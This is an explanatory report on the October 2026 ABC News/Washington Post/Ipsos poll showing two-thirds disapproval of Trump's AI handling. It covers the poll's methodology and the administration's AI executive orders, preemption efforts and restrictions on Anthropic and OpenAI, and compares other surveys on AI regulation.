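# Public disapproval of Trump's hands-off AI policy in the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

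## The poll and how it was taken

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults across the United States between 9 and 13 October 2026 about the coming elections, President Donald Trump and artificial intelligence (AI). Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. ABC News published the AI results on 21 October in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), about two weeks before the midterm elections for Congress.

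Those two results come from separate questions. In the handling question, Ipsos asked people whether they approved or disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In the regulation question, it asked whether the federal government was doing too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. ABC gave both results as "two-thirds", in a passage that also ran on the website of WOND Radio (2026), a New Jersey station. A day later, International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) gave the exact figure for the handling question, 67%. Neither result establishes that two-thirds of Americans disapprove of Trump's refusal to regulate AI, although the two shares are so close that they are easy to combine into that one finding.

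Trump's administration has preferred voluntary commitments by AI companies to new binding federal rules for them. This report calls that policy "hands-off", but nothing in ABC's account suggests that Ipsos used the term with respondents. On 29 September, ten days before the poll began, Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News.

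The AI questions were part of a longer political survey, which ABC released in stages. Three days before the AI results came out, ABC News reported in *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026) that a record share of Americans disapproved of Trump's presidency as a whole. Both results come from the same respondents.

### How Ipsos chose the respondents

Ipsos, a market research and polling company, handled the sampling, fieldwork and data processing. It described the design in the poll's topline, the document that gives the question wording and overall results (Ipsos, 2026). All 2,545 respondents belonged to KnowledgePanel, the company's standing panel of US adults, and completed the questionnaire online.

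People can join the panel only if Ipsos invites them, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*. The company draws a random sample from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses, writes to the households in English and Spanish with a small cash incentive, and telephones some of those that do not reply, according to its methodology memo, *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics*. It draws extra addresses from groups that are hard to recruit or quick to drop out, such as Hispanic households and households with young adults. Households without internet access get a tablet and a paid data plan, so the online panel can include people who would otherwise be offline, which matters more than usual in a survey about AI.

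This sort of panel also recruits its members at random, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. The memo summarizes a well-known comparison by Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, who put the same questions to KnowledgePanel members, a random telephone sample and seven volunteer samples, then checked the answers against outside statistics on topics such as health and passport ownership. The volunteer samples were less accurate, and reweighting them did not fix the problem. Ipsos has an obvious interest in that result, but the study appeared in an academic journal and a later replication found much the same.

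For each survey, Ipsos then picks members from the panel, comparing the panel's makeup with census figures and giving people from underrepresented groups a better chance of an invitation. For the April 2026 poll in the same series, Ipsos (2026) invited 3,860 members and ended with 2,560 completed interviews, about two for every three invitations. It threw out 75 respondents who had skipped at least half of their questions or rushed through the survey. The two-in-three figure slightly overstates the response because it leaves out households that never joined the panel.

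Weighting adjusts for the remaining imbalances by counting each respondent's answers as slightly more or less than one person's, until the sample matches the adult population on a list of characteristics. In April these included age, sex, race, education, income, region, party and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting reduced the share of people aged 60 and over from 37% of the April interviews to 31% of the weighted sample, and raised the share of adults who had not voted in 2024, or would not say, from 34% to 41%. Such corrections can change results on AI because opinion varies with age. In October, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

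For some questions, Ipsos split the respondents at random into half samples of 1,271 and 1,274 people, which let it ask more questions without a longer questionnaire. It asked only one half, for example, which party they trusted more to handle AI. ABC reported that several questions went to half samples but did not identify them, so it is safer to apply the wider of the two margins of error to the handling and regulation questions.

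### The margin of sampling error

A different random sample would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of sampling error is the most that a result would usually differ, because of this chance variation alone, from what Ipsos would have found by questioning every adult. For the October poll, it is plus or minus 2 percentage points for the full sample and 2.8 for a half sample.

The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number who responded. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far random samples typically fall from the true figure. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. Pollsters quote the margin for an even split in opinion, where p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25. For the full sample, the margin is 1.96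 × √(0.25/2,545) = 0.0194, or about 1.9 points. For a half sample of 1,271, it is about 2.75 points. Halving the sample widens the margin by a factor of √2, about 1.4.

The published margins of error are slightly higher because weighting, which counts some answers more than others, reduces precision. Pollsters adjust for this with the design effect, which was 1.07 in April. If October's was similar, multiplying the unadjusted margins by √1.07 gives 2.0 and 2.8, the margins Ipsos published.

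Results for supporters of a single party are based on far fewer people. A March 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll used the same panel and was almost exactly the size of an October half sample. Ipsos (2026) published that poll's margins of error for each party, and the table shows them beside the October margins.

| Group | People | Margin by the formula, in points | Published margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
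| October, all adults | 2,545 | 1.9 | 2 |
| October, registered voters | 2,032 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| October, half sample | 1,271 | 2.75 | 2.8 |
| March, all adults | 1,272 | 2.75 | 2.8 |
| March, independents and others | 505 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| March, Republicans | 383 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| March, Democrats | 358 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Republicans gave about 30% of the interviews in April. If their share was the same in October, there were about 760 Republicans in the full sample and 380 in a half sample, for margins of error of roughly 3.7 and 5.2 points. These margins don't affect the national results, where 67% represents a range of about 64% to 70% even in a half sample. They do make the Republican result on the regulation question less certain, because the majority was narrow.

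### What the margin leaves out

Sampling error is the only part of a poll's error that can be calculated with a formula. In slides from March 2026, Ipsos (2026) cited a study by Link and colleagues in which KnowledgePanel results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average, which is more than the whole published margin for the October poll. Ipsos also noted a worry across the polling industry that political attitudes affect who joins panels and who answers surveys. Weighting by party and past vote helps, but it cannot correct for a difference between, say, the Republicans who join panels and those who do not. The Ipsos memo is somewhat reassuring because it cites University of Oregon tests that found no support for a link between attitudes to regulatory issues and willingness to take part. However, those tests did not concern AI, and no census of opinion on AI exists to check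 the poll against.

The answers offered also affect the results. In the March poll, Ipsos let people say "don't know" when asked about Trump's handling of each issue, and between 5% and 10% did. In the April poll, they could only approve, disapprove or skip the question, and only 1% or 2% skipped. Approval of Trump on immigration was 40% in both polls, but disapproval was 53% in March and 59% in April. Some opinions may have changed, since the polls were five weeks apart and took place during a conflict with Iran. But a few of the people who disapprove when "don't know" isn't offered would probably choose it if it were.

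In October the approving and disapproving shares on AI add up to 97%, leaving about 3% for any other answer. If 10% of adults would have picked "don't know" but all of them instead told Ipsos they disapproved, disapproval would still have been 57% without them. But 10% may be too low for a subject as new as AI. When Ipsos offered "no opinion" on how various officials were doing their jobs, 17% chose it for Vice President JD Vance and 34% for Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell.

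Leaving out a middle option can change a poll's results more than leaving out "don't know". In March, 54% of adults described AI's impact on society as a mix of positive and negative, while 36% called it negative and 9% positive. In October, without the mixed option, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Negative and positive answers both rose steeply, which looks much more like people in the middle having to pick a side than like a change of mind. The regulation question did have a middle answer, "about the right amount", so its two-thirds result is more reliable.

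The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The October questionnaire opened with the midterm elections. Its fifth question was whether people would rather see Congress under Democrats, "to act as a check on Trump", or under Republicans, "to support Trump's agenda". The handling and regulation questions came later, so respondents reached them with Trump and the parties already in mind. The poll also covered dangers of AI, from hacking to human extinction, and people who have just rated those may be more likely to favor regulation. Measuring either effect, if there was one, would require a second version of the questionnaire with the questions in a different order.

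### Rating a president and wanting a policy

The handling question records whether people approve of Trump's performance, but not why. People can disapprove because they want stricter rules, dislike his promotion of data centers, distrust the executives he met, or disapprove of nearly everything he does. Someone who thinks the government already regulates AI too much could also disapprove.

People's general feelings about Trump strongly affect how they rate his handling of an issue. On the seven issues in the March poll, Republican approval of his handling ranged from 54% to 82%, and Democratic approval from 3% to 8%. When Ipsos asked the same people about AI's impact on society without naming Trump, the parties hardly differed, with 34% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats calling it negative. Judging a technology is different from judging a president, so the comparison is imperfect, but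 it suggests that much of any party gap on the handling question comes from views of Trump rather than views of AI.

The regulation question comes closer to measuring a policy preference. It is about the federal government, which includes Congress as well as the president, and people answer it by comparing what they think the government does with what they want it to do. They may be wrong about what it does. Someone who answers "too little" might be satisfied after learning about a federal rule they had never heard of.

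If 67% of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI and about 67% want more regulation, then anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of adults hold both opinions. ABC's figures imply that about 68% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 54% said the government was doing too little to regulate it. Those shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of Republicans apparently approved of Trump on AI and still wanted more regulation.

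It is less clear what kind of regulation they wanted more of. Some may have had in mind a safety test before a company releases a powerful model. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77% supported federal testing of advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. The question described this as a plan Trump was considering, which may have raised support among Republicans. Other respondents may think of protecting jobs or children, of faked videos, or of who pays when an AI system causes harm.

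Some respondents may also have had in mind limits on data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. ABC described the regulation question as about the "growth and development" of AI, and someone with a data center going up nearby may well take growth to mean buildings, power lines and electricity bills. Two-thirds of adults in the October poll opposed building more data centers. People who want fewer data centers and people who want safety tests would both answer "too little", but a law that satisfied one group might do nothing for the other.

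*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

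## Trump's AI policy from January 2025 to August 2026

At the time of the October poll, most federal AI policy came from executive orders, in which a president tells federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them. An order cannot create new powers, so a president normally needs Congress to pass a law to impose broad new rules on AI companies. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Trump signed three orders that set the overall direction on AI and published an action plan. None of these documents required developers to test their models or to get permission before releasing them. The administration's most forceful step against a developer was a Commerce Department letter that stayed in force for 18 days.

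| Date | Measure | Who had to act | New duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Order replacing Biden's AI policy | White House advisers, agencies | None |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Agencies, as recommendations | None, except conditions for selling to the government |
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Justice, Commerce and other agencies | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on advanced AI and security | Mainly security agencies | None; early government access to models is voluntary |
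| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department letter | Anthropic | A license requirement for two models, ended on 30 June |

### Replacing Biden's policy

President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 set a broad range of safety, security and civil rights requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. It made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

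Three days later he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed three White House advisers to review all the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order assigned work only to officials and gave developers no new reporting duty to replace the one they had lost.

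### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. These are recommendations to federal agencies, grouped under three "pillars".

The first pillar, on innovation, is the longest. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the pillar's stance clearly deregulatory. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies revise or repeal rules that hold AI back. It also recommends a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, opened under Biden. The plan says agencies should consider how heavily a state regulates AI when they award AI funding, but also that the federal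 government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws".

The second pillar covers building data centers, chip factories and power supplies. It recommends exempting many data centers from detailed environmental review and opening federal land to them. The same day, Trump signed an order to speed up data center permits. The third pillar promotes exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals.

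Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most advanced AI systems "in partnership with" their developers for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The plan described the inner workings of these systems as "poorly understood" and recommended more research, but it did not recommend making any test compulsory.

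The AI Action Plan was stricter about synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. It recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and that the government enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration was therefore willing to back a binding safety rule outside AI, at least as a condition of federal money. It also attached a condition to federal AI contracts, but this concerned political bias and said the government should buy only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias".

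At the launch, Trump said innovators should be "rewarded with a green light, not strangled with red tape", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the policy a giveaway to large technology companies at the expense of public safety.

### The order against state AI laws

Meanwhile, state legislatures were writing their own AI rules. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, according to a June 2026 overview by the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

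The technology industry and its allies in Washington wanted preemption, the use of federal law or power to override state AI laws. Congress turned them down twice in 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on these laws to a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it 99–1, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In December, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

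Trump signed his order nine days after Scalise's remark. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) pressured the states in several indirect ways. The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already overrode it.

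The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to federal broadband money that wasn't needed for building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that passed such laws, or make those states promise not to enforce the laws while receiving the money.

The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws but could also put a new federal duty on developers. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The reasoning was that if a state makes a company alter a model's truthful answers,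 for instance to even out results between racial groups, the altered answers deceive customers, so the federal ban should prevail.

Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft was not to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions applied only to the draft, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still list one as onerous.

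### What happened in the courts and Congress

The order named only one state law, Colorado's, which became the main test. The law requires those who develop or use AI systems for purposes such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring to disclose information and take steps against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, was too vague and regulated businesses outside the state, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, objecting in particular to the law's exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

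Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law, the news site AlgeriaTech reported. This was only a limited victory for the administration, because the suspension was temporary and the judge, who was granting a joint motion from the parties, did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional. The suspension was to last until Colorado's legislature had finished its session and the court had considered xAI's request for an injunction. In California, xAI had already failed to get a preliminary injunction against a law on disclosing training data, and had appealed.

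By June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described the administration's preemption effort as stalled in the courts. Democrats and some of Trump's supporters had also opposed the broadband penalty, which drew on a $42.5 billion program. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favors preemption by Congress, said the strategy had a basic weakness because a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and the challenger has to prove that the law is unconstitutional. In Colorado the Justice Department could join a company's existing case, but it would have a harder time bringing one alone.

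In March 2026 the administration went back to Congress with a legislative framework asking it to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would temporarily override some state AI laws, possibly including the frontier model measures of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

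In exchange, the draft would put federal requirements on the largest developers. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says these included independent audits that went well beyond those in the Illinois bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. So the administration and the bill's sponsors both wanted one national standard, but they did not clearly agree on what it should require.

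### The June 2026 order

By spring 2026 the most advanced models had become good enough at hacking to worry security officials, and the administration prepared an order on how the government would examine them. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing, even though the draft disclaimed any power to compel companies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one caller was David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to Trump. Trump's explanation was that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China."

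Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before other selected users received it, and the final order allowed up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about protecting government and other important computer systems. For example, it set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also created a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give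 the government early access and work with it to select "trusted partners" who will use the model before wider release. A model that threatened jobs or misled users but had little hacking ability would fall outside this process.

The 30 days run before a company shares a model with trusted partners, not before it releases the model to the public. An analysis on the legal website Just Security argued that the partners could therefore have privileged access indefinitely, which would give the government considerable control over the market if companies agreed to take part.

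Lawyers disagreed about how much the order changed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight, whereas Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasized that it kept cooperation voluntary. Both readings are compatible, since officials would see models earlier but the order gave them no power to require this. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

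### The limits on Anthropic and OpenAI

The June order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, but that does not limit powers under other laws. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to require Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

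The Commerce Department's binding order applied only to Anthropic and restricted who could use its models, without setting a general safety standard. Export controls normally cover transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called applying them to the use of a model unprecedented and legally uncertain. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

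In late June the White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July.

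Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected to the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

Some of Trump's allies thought the administration was abandoning its own policy. Sacks wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to put innovation first and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

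### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument for light regulation is that the United States is in a race, above all with China. On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, it predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most in wealth and security. If so, any rule that slows American companies also helps their rivals. In the December 2025 order, the administration argues that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

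The administration also argues that limiting regulation promotes growth. The same order credits the removal of federal barriers with "trillions of dollars of investments". The June 2026 order says the country leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

National security is the third justification, and it can support opposite policies. Trump called unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative" in his introduction to the Action Plan (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). That is a reason to let companies move fast. But the June 2026 order adds that advanced AI creates new security problems, and the Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic.

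The last argument is that differing state rules are costly. According to the December order, they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups, and some states try to regulate beyond their borders. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that, at the signing, Trump said AI companies needed a central source of approval. The order gives no estimate of what the patchwork costs. The argument also supports a single national standard more than a lenient one, since a strict federal law would end the patchwork too. The case for the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump wanted depends on the arguments about the race and growth as well.

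### How well "hands-off" fits

"Hands-off" is a mostly accurate description of the administration's policy on safety rules for AI developers. The administration repeatedly chose voluntary arrangements. The limits of presidential power only partly explain this, because it could have asked Congress for the power to require testing. The Anthropic letter was a brief exception.

The term "hands-off" is much less accurate for AI policy as a whole. The administration worked to get data centers built, promoted exports, set political conditions for federal contracts and tried to stop states from regulating. On 5 June 2026, Trump also spoke favorably of the public owning part of the leading AI companies, telling reporters "It would be a beautiful thing," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

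Altman had been promoting a public stake to the administration for a year. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had just proposed a much larger stake through a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on top AI companies. Industry supporters had in mind 1% to 5%. Trump said that if Americans shared in the profits, "they're gonna like it better", so the idea was partly a response to AI's unpopularity. Sacks opposed Sanders' bill and warned against government ownership, but he conceded that the idea appealed even to conservatives, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune.

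The government had acquired its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies. But a stake in AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). In early July, talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI were very preliminary. A stake would not regulate AI companies, and it could make regulating them harder, since the government would lose money if it delayed a profitable model.

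### Federal law in August 2026

Congress had passed very little AI legislation by August 2026. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, according to the tracker's February edition. The act regulates what people publish and what platforms leave online, not how companies develop AI.

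Under older laws, prosecutors could still charge someone who used AI to commit fraud or break into a computer, and the June order directed them to prioritize the hacking cases. The FTC could also act against a company that deceived its customers about an AI product. But Trahan said in a statement, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. She said no independent auditors checked developers' safety claims and no agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. Trahan was promoting her own bill, but the voluntary terms of the June order are consistent with her description.

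People who answered "too little" to the regulation question in October could have been thinking of any of these gaps or of the state laws that the administration was trying to override.

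## What Americans said about regulating AI before September 2026

In the October 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans said there was too little regulation of AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center had already found similar shares, 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, before the dispute over AI broke out in September. A University of Maryland program had found large majorities in favor of specific AI rules as early as March 2024, when Biden was president. Hardly any of these earlier polls mentioned Trump, so they are weak evidence of how people rated his handling of AI.

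### The Annenberg surveys

Sixty-five percent of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Seventy-seven percent of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said "too little". The research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens for the center, mostly online, between 17 February and 20 March 2026.

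The October question offered the same three answers. But Annenberg's question refers to "the government" rather than the federal government, so some respondents may have been thinking of their state as well. Annenberg also surveyed only citizens, while Ipsos surveyed adults regardless of citizenship.

The party results are much less precise than the national one. Only 115 independents took part, according to the survey's first topline, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey's design effect was 1.68, compared with 1.07 for the April ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. If the same design effect applied within each party, the margin of error for independents was 1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25/115), or about 12 points. For the 519 Republicans it was about 5.6 points, so the true Republican share could have been slightly below half.

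People who were pessimistic about AI were more likely to want regulation, but many others wanted it too. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said "too little", as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of the 84 people who expected a very positive impact.

SSRS repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July. This time 68% of 1,320 citizens said "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Among Democrats, 80% said "too little", compared with 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans.

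Before rounding, the national share rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so chance could easily explain the difference. Comparing each person's two answers among the 1,241 people who took both surveys gives a more sensitive test. In an August topline covering both surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center put the average rise among these people at 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1. Demand for regulation may have grown slightly, and it almost certainly did not shrink.

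The apparent drop among independents, from 72% to 61%, comes from a change in how Annenberg grouped people. In its August topline, Annenberg counted people who named no party as independents. This raised the number of independents in the spring survey from 115 to 162 and lowered the share of them who said "too little" to 61%, the same as in the summer.

Trump signed the June order on advanced AI between the two surveys, and the second survey began while the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic were in force. Neither step visibly reduced the demand for regulation, although Annenberg did not ask whether people had heard of them.

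Opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. If people had mainly been thinking of data centers when they answered the question about regulation, the share saying "too little" should have risen sharply too, but it did not. The demand for regulation is therefore less likely to have been just opposition to data centers, at least in responses to Annenberg's question, which did not mention the growth of AI.

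### Other wordings

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher figure from almost the same time. In a telephone survey of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. The share was 88% among Democrats, 80% among independents and 59% among Republicans. Thirteen percent of all respondents said the government was doing enough, half the share that chose "about the right amount" in Annenberg's survey.

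The two surveys overlapped, so a change in public opinion probably does not explain the gap. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and people may also answer differently on the phone. But Quinnipiac had asked the same question in April 2025, three months before the AI Action Plan came out, and 69% said the government was not doing enough.

Between 12 and 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between cautious and rapid AI development. The poll began the day after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Balara reported that only 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, so the administration's main argument had not persuaded most voters.

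A Pew Research Center survey in February 2026 had a similar result without mentioning China. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Most of the other respondents were unsure.

Fox News asked about AI regulation again in a poll of 1,002 registered voters taken May 15–18, 2026. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reported that 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Fox News (2026) reported that Republicans were nearly as likely to choose the public interest (77%) as Democrats (83%) and independents (82%).

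The 80% probably overstates support for strict rules, because few people want to oppose "the public interest". Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup question that made the tradeoff more explicit. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. However, wanting to maintain rules is not quite the same as wanting new ones, and few federal rules on AI developers existed to be maintained.

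### A survey that gave both sides' arguments

People can tell a pollster they want more AI regulation without having thought about higher prices or delayed products, and some might change their minds after hearing opposing arguments. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents the opponents' case before asking them to decide.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, starting a week after the White House released the AI Action Plan. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes. It began with a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers and then described a proposal. Any new AI program used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, would have to pass a test by the government or an approved outside body before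 going into general use.

Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each one was. The opposing arguments included claims that the proposal would reduce innovation and raise costs for consumers, and that existing laws already make companies liable for harm. Another, close to the administration's position, was that the industry had voluntarily committed to testing its products and could move faster than the government. Finally, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10 and said whether they favored or opposed it.

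Many people found arguments on both sides convincing. Each opposing argument convinced between 59% and 69% of people, with the one about voluntary testing at 64%. Each supporting argument convinced between 77% and 84%. In the end, 79% favored compulsory testing, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

Support was almost as high for government audits of AI programs already in use (78%) and for making companies disclose, on request, how they had trained their systems (74%). When the Program for Public Consultation asked about the same proposals in March 2024, 81% supported testing, according to its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support had barely changed under a new president.

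This is stronger evidence than an answer of "too little" because people were judging a specific rule, with a penalty for failing the test, and still supported it after reading the main objections. It also helps show what kind of regulation people want. The proposal covered the same sort of decisions as the Colorado law that the Justice Department later challenged in court, and it required testing before use, which is a heavier burden than disclosure.

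The survey also has weaknesses. Its respondents came from volunteer panels rather than a randomly recruited one. The argument in favor always came first, and the proposal compared AI testing with drug testing, which most people already accept. Experts from both sides reviewed the text, but a real campaign against a bill would be longer and harsher than five short paragraphs. The proposal also concerned AI used for decisions about individuals, so the results do not show how people would judge a rule on the most advanced general models.

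### Polls paid for by campaigners

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, ran the poll that most directly compared support for voluntary and compulsory rules. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, the month Trump set up voluntary government access to new models. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

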